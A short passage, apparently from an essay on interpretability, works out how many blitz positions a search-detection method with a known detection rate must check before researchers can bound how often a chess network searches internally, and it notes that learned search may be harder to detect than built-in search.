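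The evidence would need a known detection rate, which researchers could measure by building searches into test networks and recording how many their method finds. If the method found 80% of them and then found none in 400 random blitz positions, they could say with 95% confidence that the network searches in fewer than 1% of such positions. A method that found only 20% would need about 1,500 positions for the same conclusion. Both calculations assume that a search produced by training is as easy to detect as a built-in one, and it may well be harder.
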